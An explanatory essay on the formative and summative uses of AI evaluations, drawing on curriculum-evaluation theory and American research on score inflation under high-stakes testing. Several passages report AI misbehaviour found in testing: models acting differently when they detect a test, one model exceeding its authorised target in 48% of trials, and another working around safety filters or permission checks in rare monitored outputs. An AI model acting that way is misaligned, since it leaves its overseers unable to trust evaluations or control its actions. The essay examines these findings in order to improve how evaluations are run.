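# Formative and summative uses of AI evaluations, and what happens when one test serves both

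## What AI evaluations are and which decisions they inform

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It can be a set of exam questions with an answer key, a faulty program for the model to repair, or a staged office task in which the model has a chance to cheat. While a model is being developed, engineers use its scores to decide what to change. Once it is finished, managers at the company, and sometimes government officials, use scores to judge whether it can be released to the public. In school testing, educators call these two uses formative and summative, and they have long argued over what happens when one test has to serve both.

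The models discussed here are general-purpose, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs have learned patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data, and can apply them to many tasks, including writing, programming and answering science questions.

### One model from pretraining to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how developers build such a model. They first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. During pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (its "weights") whenever it makes mistakes. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much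 use as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic finished in early 2026, is a good example to follow. In the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, Anthropic explains that it took "snapshots", or saved versions, of the model at various points in training. These are more commonly called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, so testers can put the same questions to a series of them and see how the scores change. Anthropic also kept a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards.

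Early signs in training suggested that this model would be unusually strong. Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review of a model's behaviour before staff could use an early version widely. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February. Further testing showed that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested it on cyberattacks, loss of human control, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the end, Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners, to use for defending software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public with added safeguards.

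The tests on this model informed at least three decisions: whether employees could use it, who outside the company could have it, and whether training should continue. Anthropic had previously titled the relevant chapter of its system cards "Release decision process", but dropped that title partly because the same risk assessment also informs "how and whether to continue ongoing model training".

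Near the end of the process, the developer chooses a release candidate, the version it proposes to ship. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, says that the company generally tests several snapshots during training and bases its final judgement on the candidate together with the trend leading up to it. A system card can therefore include results from earlier snapshots as well as from the candidate. For example, the experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for help with biological weapons mostly worked with an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic considered representative.

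### Benchmarks, and the thing a score stands for

A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of items and a fixed scoring rule, which allows people to compare models. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. When many models approach the maximum score, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated. Red-teaming is much less standardized. A group of people or an automated system looks for failures by attacking the model, changing tactics along the way. Red-teamers can adapt their attacks to the model they are testing, but two teams may well report different findings.

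An evaluation is meant to measure some ability or tendency, called the construct, but its score can change when the construct does not. For example, OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, describes a test for a program that summarises transcripts. The program has to reach at least 0.40 on a measure called ROUGE-L over 1,000 transcripts, along with a separate mark for coherence. The construct is the quality of the summaries, but ROUGE measures how far their wording overlaps with that of reference summaries. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that this overlap does not guarantee that a summary is factually right. A program could improve its score from 0.35 to 0.45 by using more of the reference writers' favourite phrases, without getting better at summarising.

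How much this matters depends on what the score is for. El Filali and Bedar separate three purposes that people often confuse. An engineer who has just changed the training data wants to know whether anything broke. If a small model suddenly loses 20 points on a general-knowledge benchmark, something did, and the absolute score hardly matters. A customer choosing between models wants a ranking. A scientist wants to know how well models reason. El Filali and Bedar consider this the most fragile use, because people haven't agreed on a definition of reasoning even for humans. Someone deciding whether to release a model is closer to the scientist than to the engineer, because she needs a score that reflects the construct the test is meant to measure, not just one that changes when the model breaks.

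### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning developers have long split their data to keep scores from being misleading. Suppose a developer building a spam filter has 1,000 emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. She randomly assigns 700 to training, 150 to validation and 150 to the test.

The filter learns from the 700 training emails. One version might memorize them, scoring 100% on them but little better than chance on new ones. This is called overfitting, and it is why developers don't judge a filter by its score on the training emails. To detect overfitting, the developer builds twenty versions with different settings, runs each on the 150 validation emails and keeps the best, which classifies 141 correctly, or 94%.

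That 94% is probably too high. The winner came first partly because it is good and partly because those 150 emails happened to suit it. So the developer runs it once on the 150 test emails, which she hasn't used to make any choices. It gets 135 right, or 90%, which is the number she can honestly give a customer.

Suppose she is disappointed with the 90%, so she looks at the 15 errors, adjusts the filter, and runs the test again. The emails are the same, but they are now validation data because she has used them to make a choice. To get another score that her adjustments haven't influenced, she needs new emails. Whether data counts as test data depends on how people use the results, regardless of the file's label.

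Overfitting is improvement on particular test items that does not carry over to new items of the same kind. Contamination is the presence of test items, or their answers, in the training data. If 30 of the 150 test emails in the example were also in the training data, the filter could classify all 30 correctly because it was trained on them. With its usual 90% on the other 120, it would score 138 out of 150, or 92%, without being any better than before. Contamination can happen by accident and without anyone knowing. Overfitting can happen without contamination. The developer's choice among twenty versions produced some overfitting even though no validation email was in the training data.

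The division into training, validation and test data mostly doesn't hold for large language models, because developers don't start with a single dataset and split it. The training text comes from all over the internet and may include questions from well-known benchmarks, and the benchmarks come from universities, companies and outside testers. Bengio and colleagues list this contamination, along with outdated and overly narrow tests, among the causes of what they call the "evaluation gap", the failure of test results to predict how a system performs in real use. Whether a benchmark serves as validation or test data for a given model depends on what the developer did with earlier scores, which outsiders can seldom see.

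### What a model can do and what it does

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when it tries. Tendency evaluations, which Anthropic calls "propensity" evaluations, measure what it does when it has the choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement (September 2026) reports both kinds. The model's score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is a capability result. The tendency result comes from a test OpenAI built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also separates its chapter on alignment, meaning whether the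 model behaves as intended, from its assessments of dangerous capabilities.

A capability test can underestimate a model's ability if the model refuses to answer. A model that won't discuss viruses scores badly on a virology exam whatever it knows, and a user who finds a way around the refusal will get the knowledge anyway. Anthropic therefore used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for the biology tests on which refusals would have lowered its scores. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risk, instead leaves refused questions out of the count in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Scored this way, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61% on a virology exam where the baseline for human experts is 21.6%. That score reflects what the model knows, not what an ordinary user could get out of the released product.

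A tendency test can give too favourable a result because it samples behaviour in a few staged situations, and models encounter many others in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Even without evaluation awareness, tests can miss rare behaviour. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. If a model does something once in 10,000 tries, a test with 300 trials has about a 3% chance of detecting it.

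Developers also hope for different results from different tests. For most capabilities, a higher score helps sell the product. For dangerous ones, such as help with weapons, a low score makes release easier, so the person deciding has to ask whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit the ability. On tests of good behaviour, the engineers who train the model and the managers who want to release it want the same score, and training can often produce it.

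### What a release decision rests on

A release decision settles whether a model becomes available and, usually, to whom and with which safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents a single underlying model under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations with a suitable purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. Test results can affect both who gets access and which safeguards apply. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

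Governments also rely on evaluations. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. El Filali and Bedar note that the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain. Companies therefore largely choose the tests for their own models.

Bengio and colleagues rightly say that decisions about release rely only "partially" on evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most objective tests, and that the company was falling back on noisy trends and the impressions of employees who had used the model. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but he would like to know in advance what score on the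 biology tests would change the answer. Although scores alone do not settle these decisions, they are the part of the evidence that an outsider can most easily check, and a company that wants to justify a release will cite them.

Engineers also work to improve evaluation results. OpenAI advises its customers to practise "eval-driven development", to test early and often, and to use evaluation data to improve the product once their evaluations measure performance consistently. This is sound engineering, since a developer who ignored her own test results would build worse and probably less safe models.

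A problem arises when developers work to improve a test score and that score then informs the decision to release the model. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. It ran one test of hazardous requests with the product's external biology filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse. The model refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. (With the filters on, the system blocked every request throughout.) SecureBio reported this on 30 October, OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new version without filters refused 100% of the requests on the same test. OpenAI may have restored a general habit of refusing dangerous requests, or it may have produced refusals only for requests that resemble the ones in the test. The score would be 100% either way, so it is unclear how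 much the person deciding on release should rely on a score that the developers have been working to raise.

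## Formative and summative use as defined in education

SecureBio's refusal test first revealed a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra to OpenAI and then provided evidence about the updated version. Educators have called these two uses formative and summative since 1967, when the philosopher Michael Scriven published "The Methodology of Evaluation", an essay on how to judge school curricula. He wrote it partly in response to the psychologist Lee Cronbach.

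### Cronbach and Scriven

In the 1960s, teams of specialists in the United States were writing new school courses with public money. Cahen (1971), in *Problems and Issues in Contemporary Evaluation*, cites an estimate that the National Science Foundation, a government agency, put more than $100 million into the major projects in eleven years. These courses needed to be evaluated. As Clinton and Hattie (2024) recount in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, Cronbach argued in 1963 that evaluation contributes more to education when it improves a course "while it is still fluid" than when it appraises a product already on the market. He later added that it was not the evaluator's job to decide alone whether a programme was worthwhile.

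In *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*, the German version of his essay, Scriven (1972) separates the goals of evaluation from its roles. The goal is always to find out how good something is, including how well it works, whether it works better than the alternatives and whether it justifies its cost. The procedure is much the same for a coffee machine as for a curriculum. The evaluator collects data on performance, combines them using weighted criteria, and must justify the data, the weights and the criteria. The roles are the uses people make of the answer, which vary widely. An evaluation can help train teachers, support a request for higher taxes or inform a purchase.

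Scriven named two of these roles. In formative evaluation, the institution developing a curriculum keeps the results internal and uses them to improve the curriculum. A team might ask, for example, whether its course teaches pupils to tell a prejudice from a political opinion, and whether this takes too many lessons. In summative evaluation, the results go to outsiders, such as school officials who must decide whether the finished curriculum is enough of an improvement over the alternatives to justify the cost of introducing it.

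Scriven thought that educators were neglecting the summative role out of kindness. Evaluation frightened teachers, so people stressed how constructive it was and passed over its role in judging whether something is any good. As a counterexample to Cronbach, he cited a set of successful but racist primary school books from the late 1950s. It took a negative summative evaluation to get them out of the schools. He concluded that curriculum projects need both roles, and he saw formative evaluation as part of any rational attempt to do well in the summative one. AI developers follow this recommendation when they test a model throughout training.

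An evaluator who works closely with a team learns what it is trying to do, but Scriven worried that she might also come to share its aims and lose the independence needed for a final judgement. He therefore wanted different people in the formative and summative roles where possible, although the team's own evaluator could help plan the final study. Cahen compares the independent evaluators to *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests products for buyers. Using separate evaluators guards against a biased judge, but not against curriculum writers who already know the questions.

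### Bloom's classroom tests and Stake's soup

Two years after Scriven's essay, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom applied the word "formative" to the testing of pupils. *From formative evaluation to formative assessment*, a history for teachers from MESHGuides, quotes his definition of formative tests as brief tests that teachers and students use "as aids in the learning process". In Bloom's system, teachers divided a course into units and gave a short test on each to show what pupils still had to learn before the final exam. He accepted that teachers might grade these tests but thought they worked much better when kept separate from grading.

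Scriven wanted formative and summative evaluation kept separate so that people who had grown too close to a project would not distort the final judgement, while Bloom wanted to stop the final judgement from interfering with learning. Wiliam's *An Integrative Summary of the Research Literature* lends Bloom some support, finding across several reviews that using an assessment to determine grades appears to reduce how much it helps learning. An AI company could have the same problem if its staff stopped running unflattering tests because every result went into the release file. The concern about release tests is closer to Scriven's, because the final judgement may suffer.

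Robert Stake, another of the field's founders, gave the usual example. When the cook tastes the soup, the tasting is formative because the cook can still add salt, and when the guests taste it, the tasting is summative. Clinton and Hattie complicate this example with a Michelin inspector, whose opinion is summative for readers of the guide and formative for the chef.

Scriven was unhappy with how people used his terms, and in 1991 he published a list of eight fallacies about them, which Clinton and Hattie have since extended to fifteen. He denied that the two are intrinsically different types of evaluation. He also denied that formative evaluation can be more casual, because a careless test during development leads to the wrong corrections. He thought a formative evaluator should warn the team if the product is heading for failure, as well as suggest small improvements, and he called such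 a warning an "early-warning summative". He noted in 1996 that a formative evaluation can become summative by default, when a budget decision is due and the people making it have no other evidence.

### A test, a time or a use

Different people use "formative" and "summative" to describe a kind of test, a point in time, or a use of results. Test publishers favour the first meaning and have relabelled products as "formative assessments". Clinton and Hattie describe a dispute over the label in New Zealand, where Hattie's team was developing a national assessment system called e-asTTle. The government and teachers' groups wanted to call it formative assessment, but the developers, with Scriven's help, resisted because schools could use the results either way. Teachers had asked for formative assessments but at first used the tests more for summative purposes, so the label would not have shown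 how schools were using them.

Timing is a better guide, since people mostly try to improve things before they finish them. Several of the definitions Wiliam collects require formative assessment to take place during instruction, and many educators seem to think in these terms too. For *Summative and formative assessment*, Taras (2008) surveyed 50 education lecturers, who train teachers. In defining summative assessment, 80% of them used the word "end" or "final", and 20% said it could not supply a mid-course grade, even though such a grade is a judgement of the work so far. Only 28% mentioned feedback when they defined formative assessment, yet 80% were sure they understood how formative and summative assessment relate. The survey was small and covered only one English university.

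Timing does not distinguish formative from summative evaluation when people use an early result to make a final decision, or a final result to make an improvement. Scriven gave the example of a book review, which is a summative evaluation of the first edition and becomes formative evidence for the second if the author revises the book.

In 1996 Wiliam and Paul Black argued that "formative" and "summative" describe the function of an assessment, because the same test, and even the same results, can serve both functions. An assessment is formative when it leads to action that improves performance. When an assessment is summative, the priority is that a result means the same thing for different people and in different settings. A grade of B is not much use to an employer if it stands for different levels of knowledge at two schools. Equal scores for two AI models are similarly hard to compare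 if one developer has worked on that test for months and the other has never seen it.

Definitions differ on whether intended or actual use makes an evaluation formative. In *Formative, Preformative, and Proformative Evaluation*, Scriven defines the terms by purpose. People carry out formative evaluation to improve a thing, and summative evaluation to provide a basis for deciding what to do with it. In his view, an evaluation can be formative without producing an improvement, since the evaluator cannot make anyone follow her advice. Black and Wiliam set a stricter condition in 2009, that assessment is formative to the extent that teachers or learners use the evidence to make better, or better founded, decisions about what to do next. Wiliam explains that if intentions were enough, data that never affected anybody's learning could count as formative.

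James, in *Assessment in schools*, also separates intended from actual uses, and warns that results fit for one purpose may not be fit for another. She cites Paul Newton, who identified 22 purposes of assessment. The terms "formative" and "summative" can hardly cover them all, and Scriven never believed that they did. He used a third term, "ascriptive", for evaluations by people who only want to know the answer. A researcher who compares the scores of old and new models just to study progress, not to fix or approve a model, is doing ascriptive evaluation.

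Taras dissents most strongly in *Back to Basics*, arguing that the emphasis on use has done harm. On her account, every assessment starts with a judgement against some standard, which is summative, and becomes formative when someone uses the feedback to improve the work. The purpose doesn't change how a marker should judge an essay, so teachers need not assess everything twice. Nobody can control how others will use a result, and an informal exercise may end up deciding something important. She recommends carrying out every assessment with the care that people usually reserve for important ones.

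Taras is right about any single occasion, since a scoring program marks an answer the same way whether an engineer or a release manager is waiting for the result. Over a series of occasions, use matters because each formative use changes the model that takes the next test. Even a careful marker can't tell from the answers that a model reached 90% after its developers had spent a month studying the questions.

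For AI evaluations, actual use is the most workable criterion for telling formative from summative, because a reader of a score needs to know what the developers changed in response to earlier results and what decision now depends on this one. But outsiders often can't establish either fact, and even insiders may learn only afterwards what a result was for. Here, formative use means using a test result to change the thing tested while it is still being made, and summative use means using a test result to judge the finished thing for someone who must decide about it.

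### Three hard cases in AI development

A developer might run a benchmark of 500 programming problems every Friday for twenty weeks, and once more on the day managers decide whether to release the model. The problems and the scoring rule stay the same throughout. In weeks when engineers adjust the training data in response to the score, they are using it formatively. In weeks when nobody acts on it, the score is just a record. The release-day run is summative, but how far the managers should trust it depends on how the engineers used the earlier results. If they only checked that nothing had broken, the final score is probably close to what a fresh set of similar problems would give. It may be much higher than that if they collected the failed problems every week and bought training data to match.

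The same developer might save twenty checkpoints and release whichever scored highest. This is also formative use, because the test determines which checkpoint becomes the product, even though nobody alters a checkpoint in response to it. A result can also change roles after the test. If the managers reject the model and send it back with a list of failed problems, a result they obtained for a summative purpose becomes formative. If the testing budget runs out in week seventeen, that Friday's score may be all they have, and it becomes summative by default.

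A red-team exercise is harder to classify because it produces findings as well as a score. Suppose a red team finds twelve ways to get a model to explain how to make a poison, and the engineers patch all twelve. This is a formative use of the findings, and probably a good one. If the company then announces in its system card that experts red-teamed the model and that it fixed every problem they found, it is using the same exercise summatively. The exercise supports less than readers may think, because the red team tested the model before it was patched. Running the twelve attacks again shows whether the patches stop those twelve. Whether the model would resist a thirteenth depends on whether the engineers fixed the underlying weakness, and testing that requires attacks the engineers haven't seen.

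An audit by independent outsiders can be formative. Scriven distinguished five levels of formative evaluation, all of which precede the final revision. At the lowest level, authors improve their own work. The next four are criticism from colleagues outside the development group, trials with the developers' support, trials in which typical users work on their own, and a full-scale study by external experts. If auditors test a model in October and the developer retrains it in response before a November release, the audit was formative. If the developer releases the audited version unchanged, the report is summative for a regulator who relies on it.

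The developer will read the report in either case and may use it to improve the next model. Cahen remarks that where innovation is continuous, a summative evaluation serves as the first stage of a new formative one. An audit can therefore provide uncontaminated evidence about one model and also contribute to the development of its successor. Auditors who reuse the same questions a year later can't assume that the questions had no influence on the new model.

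### How far validation and test data match

Formative and summative use resemble validation and test data in machine learning, because in both cases how people use the results matters more than what they call the test.

The resemblance is limited because "summative" describes what someone wants a result for, whereas "test data", properly speaking, are data that have influenced none of the developer's choices. A summative result need not come from such data. If the developer of the spam filter had told her customer about the 94% from the validation emails, she would have been using that number summatively, and it would still have been too high. A score can therefore be inflated even when an important decision depends on it.

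Her test emails also came from the same random draw as the training emails, so 90% was a fair estimate of how the filter would do on similar ones. Release managers usually want to know something much broader, such as whether a model would help strangers make weapons in conversations that no tester has thought of. Keeping a multiple-choice exam secret from the developer protects against overfitting, but the exam may still be a poor guide to what the model would do in those conversations.

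Developers can also learn about a test without learning any of its items. Suppose a company finds out that its auditors like to disguise dangerous requests as scenes from a novel, so it writes its own examples in that style and trains the model to refuse them. The auditors return with 100 new requests disguised as fiction, and the model refuses them all. The improvement carries over to new items of the same kind, so this isn't overfitting. But if the model still complies when the same requests are disguised as chemistry homework, its score has risen by more than its general tendency to refuse, which is score inflation. Testing the model on new items in the old style would not reveal this.

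Summative evaluation also includes a step after measurement that the split does not. A test set gives an estimate, such as 90%, and someone must then judge whether 90% is good enough, given the alternatives and the consequences of errors.

### The argument against one test for both uses

The case against letting the same test steer development and inform the release decision has four premises:

1. Developers act on a test's results.
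2. Their actions raise the score more than they raise the construct.
3. The people who decide on release read the score as evidence of the construct.
4. No separate evidence corrects the error.

If all four are true, release decisions are worse informed than they would be with a test that the developers had not acted on.

Suppose a company will release a model only if it refuses at least 75% of dangerous requests. The model at first refuses 60%, both on the company's test and in general. The engineers work on the failures until it refuses 80% on the test and 66% in general. The score has risen by 20 points but the construct, the general refusal rate, has risen by only 6, so 14 points of the rise are inflation. The managers see 80% and release a model that is 9 points short of their own standard. If the standard were 60%, the inflation would not have changed their decision, because the true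 rate of 66% would also have met it.

The engineers' work produced 6 points of real improvement. If the company had hidden the test from them and given them nothing else to work with, it would have had a more trustworthy score for a worse model. The argument applies only to reusing the same test for the decision, so it doesn't undermine Cronbach's case for formative evaluation. For dangerous capabilities, a low score favours release, so the worry is instead that the score falls by more than the capability does.

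Developers act on some results, as OpenAI advises its customers to do, but a company may withhold some tests from the people who train the model. The premise has to hold for the test that informs the release decision.

Formative evaluation aims to improve the ability being tested, not just the score. But education research gives a reason to expect scores to improve more than the ability, even when teachers don't drill pupils for a particular exam. Wiliam describes a 2002 study by Ruiz-Primo and colleagues, who measured the effects of science teaching with tests at different distances from the lessons. If pupils had counted a pendulum's swings in 15 seconds, a close test might ask them to time ten swings instead. A more distant test assessed the same concept in a way that required some transfer. For one of the teaching programmes, the average effect was 1.26 standard deviations (a unit based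 on how widely pupils' scores vary) on the close test and 0.26 on the more distant one. The pupils may have learned exactly what the lessons taught, but using the close test to measure how well they could transfer the concept would have overestimated the gain almost fivefold.

Inflation also does less damage when decision-makers don't rely on the score. If Anthropic decides by "vibes", as Mowshowitz thinks, an inflated benchmark may mislead readers of the system card more than the company. Inflation also matters little to a manager who uses the score to detect sudden drops, unless it is large enough to hide one.

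Managers may also have evidence that corrects the error, such as a test that the engineers never saw or records of how the model behaved when staff used it. If they knew that this kind of engineering usually adds about 14 points, they could subtract them. Clinton and Hattie similarly recommend that teachers compare test scores with pupils' work and their own observations, and ask for a second opinion. But the additional evidence must not have the same fault. If the same engineers have spent months trying to raise the model's scores on five benchmarks, it may score an inflated 80% on all five.

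## Teaching to the test in schools and what it did to scores

For decades, American states have used the same tests to judge schools and to improve teaching. Depending on the state, the results help decide which pupils graduate, which schools face sanctions and what some teachers earn. Teachers also use the results, or last year's questions, to change their lessons so that pupils score higher next time. This is the longest record of one test with both summative and formative uses, and researchers have repeatedly checked whether scores rose by more than learning did.

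*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) treats the problem as a case of Campbell's law. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it should monitor. He thus predicted misleading scores and worse teaching, but not the size of either effect.

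### How teachers respond

Daniel Koretz, an education researcher known for his work on score inflation, compares a test to a political poll because both rely on a small sample (Education Week, 2008). A pollster can leave out most voters, and a test can leave out most of a subject with little harm when the stakes are low. But high stakes give teachers a reason to concentrate on the part the test covers.

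Teachers sometimes respond as the state hoped, by putting in more hours or teaching better. Pupils then learn more of the whole subject, so their scores rise in line with what they know and are not inflated.

Teachers can also move time from material that the test omits to material that it covers, which Koretz calls reallocation. Suppose a maths curriculum contains 100 skills, the test covers the same 40 every year, and pupils have mastered half of the tested skills and half of the untested ones. After teachers shift their time, pupils master 70% of the tested skills but only 40% of the others. Their score rises from 50% to 70%, but the number of skills they have mastered rises only from 50 to 52. This can happen even though all the tested skills are worth teaching, so Koretz insists that scores can become inflated even on a test that matches the curriculum well. Reallocation is harmless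 only if the neglected material doesn't matter to the people who use the score. Ho and Polikoff describe an analysis of 138 pairs of state standards and tests, which found that the tests routinely omitted certain areas of the standards year after year.

Coaching, in Koretz's sense, targets features of the test that aren't part of the subject. A pupil who learns to eliminate wrong multiple-choice options and guess among the rest will score higher in reading without reading any better. Cheating, such as correcting pupils' answer sheets, raises scores without teaching pupils anything. In Chicago, the economists Jacob and Levitt used unusual patterns in scores to estimate that staff cheated in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. Small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated.

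### Bringing back a discarded test

Researchers detect score inflation by comparing results on the high-stakes test with results on an audit test, which measures the same construct but which nobody has much reason to prepare for. If scores rise on the high-stakes test but barely change on the audit test, most of the rise is probably inflation.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports the first such study, done in a large, poor, unnamed urban school district. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to a similar one. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, where teachers no longer had any reason to prepare students for it.

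The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in years and tenths of a year of schooling. A score of 3.7 was the national average for third-graders in spring. In maths, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986, 3.7 on the new test in 1987, and about 4.3 on the new test by 1990. The published results suggested that the schools had recovered, but on the old test the median school scored only 3.83 in 1990, about four months of schooling below the 1986 median. After the researchers adjusted for the old test's outdated national averages, the gap between the two tests in 1990 was about six months, and in five of the 36 schools it was a year or more.

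Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, but this can't easily explain a gap of six months. To check, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of the new test, with different questions built to the same design. These pupils also had nothing at stake, but their scores came within one month of their official ones. Practice may have raised their scores enough to hide a small loss of effort.

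Pupils did about as well on the parallel form, which had new questions of the same kind, but worse on another test of the same subject. This also suggests that teachers had not simply drilled the exact questions. Scores were inflated with little overfitting, which limits how well newly written AI test sets can work as audit tests if they keep the old style.

The researchers also wrote a test with open-ended questions that covered the same content. Since such questions are harder, they first calibrated the test in two other districts. Pupils scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading on this test than on the district's test.

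The other reading results were mixed. The median school gained only one month on the new test between 1987 and 1990, so there was little gain that could have been inflated, and in 1990 it scored about the same on both tests. But reading scores on the old test had fallen by about four months since 1986. Either the 1986 scores had been inflated, or the district's pupils had become worse readers.

### State tests against the national test

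The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils take every few years, can be used to audit whole states. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover much more of a subject, and it gives no results for individual pupils or schools. Teachers therefore have little to gain from preparing pupils for it.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, used the national NAEP tests to examine the "Texas miracle", a dramatic rise in scores on the state's own test, the TAAS. Pupils had to pass the TAAS to graduate, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how much they were paid. After each round, the state published the questions and wrote similar new ones. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on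 the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, about the same as nationally. In fourth-grade maths, Texan scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than nationally, although the TAAS gains between 1994 and 1998 were larger still.

The researchers also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texan schools. Pupils who did well on TAAS maths tended to do well on another maths test, with a correlation of 0.46 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Such correlations normally get stronger when researchers compare school averages instead of individual pupils, as they did among the three other tests. But the correlation between TAAS maths and the other maths test fell to 0.02, so a school's average on the state test did not predict its average on the other test in these schools. Klein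 and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from 20 schools that they had not chosen to represent the state, but one would expect this pattern if schools differed in how much they coached.

Other comparisons that Ho and Polikoff report point the same way, with gaps of different sizes.

| Comparison | Gain on state test (standard deviations) | Gain on NAEP | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98 | 0.31–0.49 | 0.13–0.15 | Klein and colleagues |
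| New York, grade 8 maths, 2005–09 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 | Ho and Polikoff |
| 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 | Ho and Polikoff |
| Four states, maths, 1992–2003 | 0.09 a year | 0.05 a year | Ho and Polikoff |
| Four states, reading, 1992–2003 | 0.06 a year | 0.02 a year | Ho and Polikoff |

Kentucky tried to avoid inflated scores by using a different kind of test. Its system, KIRIS, relied on performance assessments, in which pupils produce work of their own. According to Koretz and Barron (1999), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, policymakers were turning to such assessments because holding schools accountable for multiple-choice scores had often inflated them. KIRIS scores seem to have been inflated too. The economist Derek Neal lists Koretz and Barron's study among those in which scores on a high-stakes test and a lower-stakes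 test of the same subject diverged. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Some later progress was real. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that the state's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, and that the gain held up when a researcher accounted for pupils whom schools had excluded from the test.

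Neal's list also includes Brian Jacob's 2005 study of Chicago, which in the 1990s began requiring pupils in certain grades to pass a test before moving up. Chicago's scores diverged in the same way.

A gap between two trends can have causes other than inflation. Ho and Polikoff point out that state scores could rise faster than NAEP scores if weaker pupils began to skip only the state test, or if pupils began to try harder on the state test alone. A constant difference in effort would not produce this gap, because it would affect the first year as much as the last. Teachers may also have taught useful parts of the state curriculum that NAEP covers poorly. Because of such differences, Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, consider the simple comparison useful only when the gap is very large. New York's fivefold gap looks large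 enough. In the four-state maths figures, NAEP gains were more than half as big as the state gains, and ordinary differences between the tests could explain much of that gap.

### Neal's argument for two systems

American states want their tests both to measure how achievement changes over time and to give teachers a reason to teach well. Neal (2013) argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that the features that make a test good at the first make it bad at the second, so better test design is unlikely to remove the problem.

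Suppose officials want to know whether this year's fifth-graders are better at maths than last year's. If the two tests share no questions, a higher average could mean better pupils or easier questions. Test developers therefore repeat some questions, often 20% or more, or try questions out on other pupils first. They also keep the format and style consistent. But repeated questions and familiar formats let teachers coach pupils for the test, and Neal thinks it is practically impossible to keep everything secret once the stakes are high.

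Neal's best example is the regulation exam for the American accounting qualification, which has computer simulations as well as multiple-choice questions. Its content and format stayed about the same from 2005 to 2010, and the pass rate rose from just over 40% to over 50%. In 2011 the examiners changed the format without significantly changing the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth in one year. Accounting courses are very unlikely to have got that much worse so quickly. Neal infers that test-preparation companies had learned to coach for the old format, and that their advice no longer worked.

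He proposes two separate systems. A stable, low-stakes test would track pupils' achievement over the years. A second test, with new questions in unpredictable formats, would judge teachers by how their pupils ranked against others who had started at a similar level. Ranking doesn't require comparable scores from year to year, so the developers could change this test as much as they liked.

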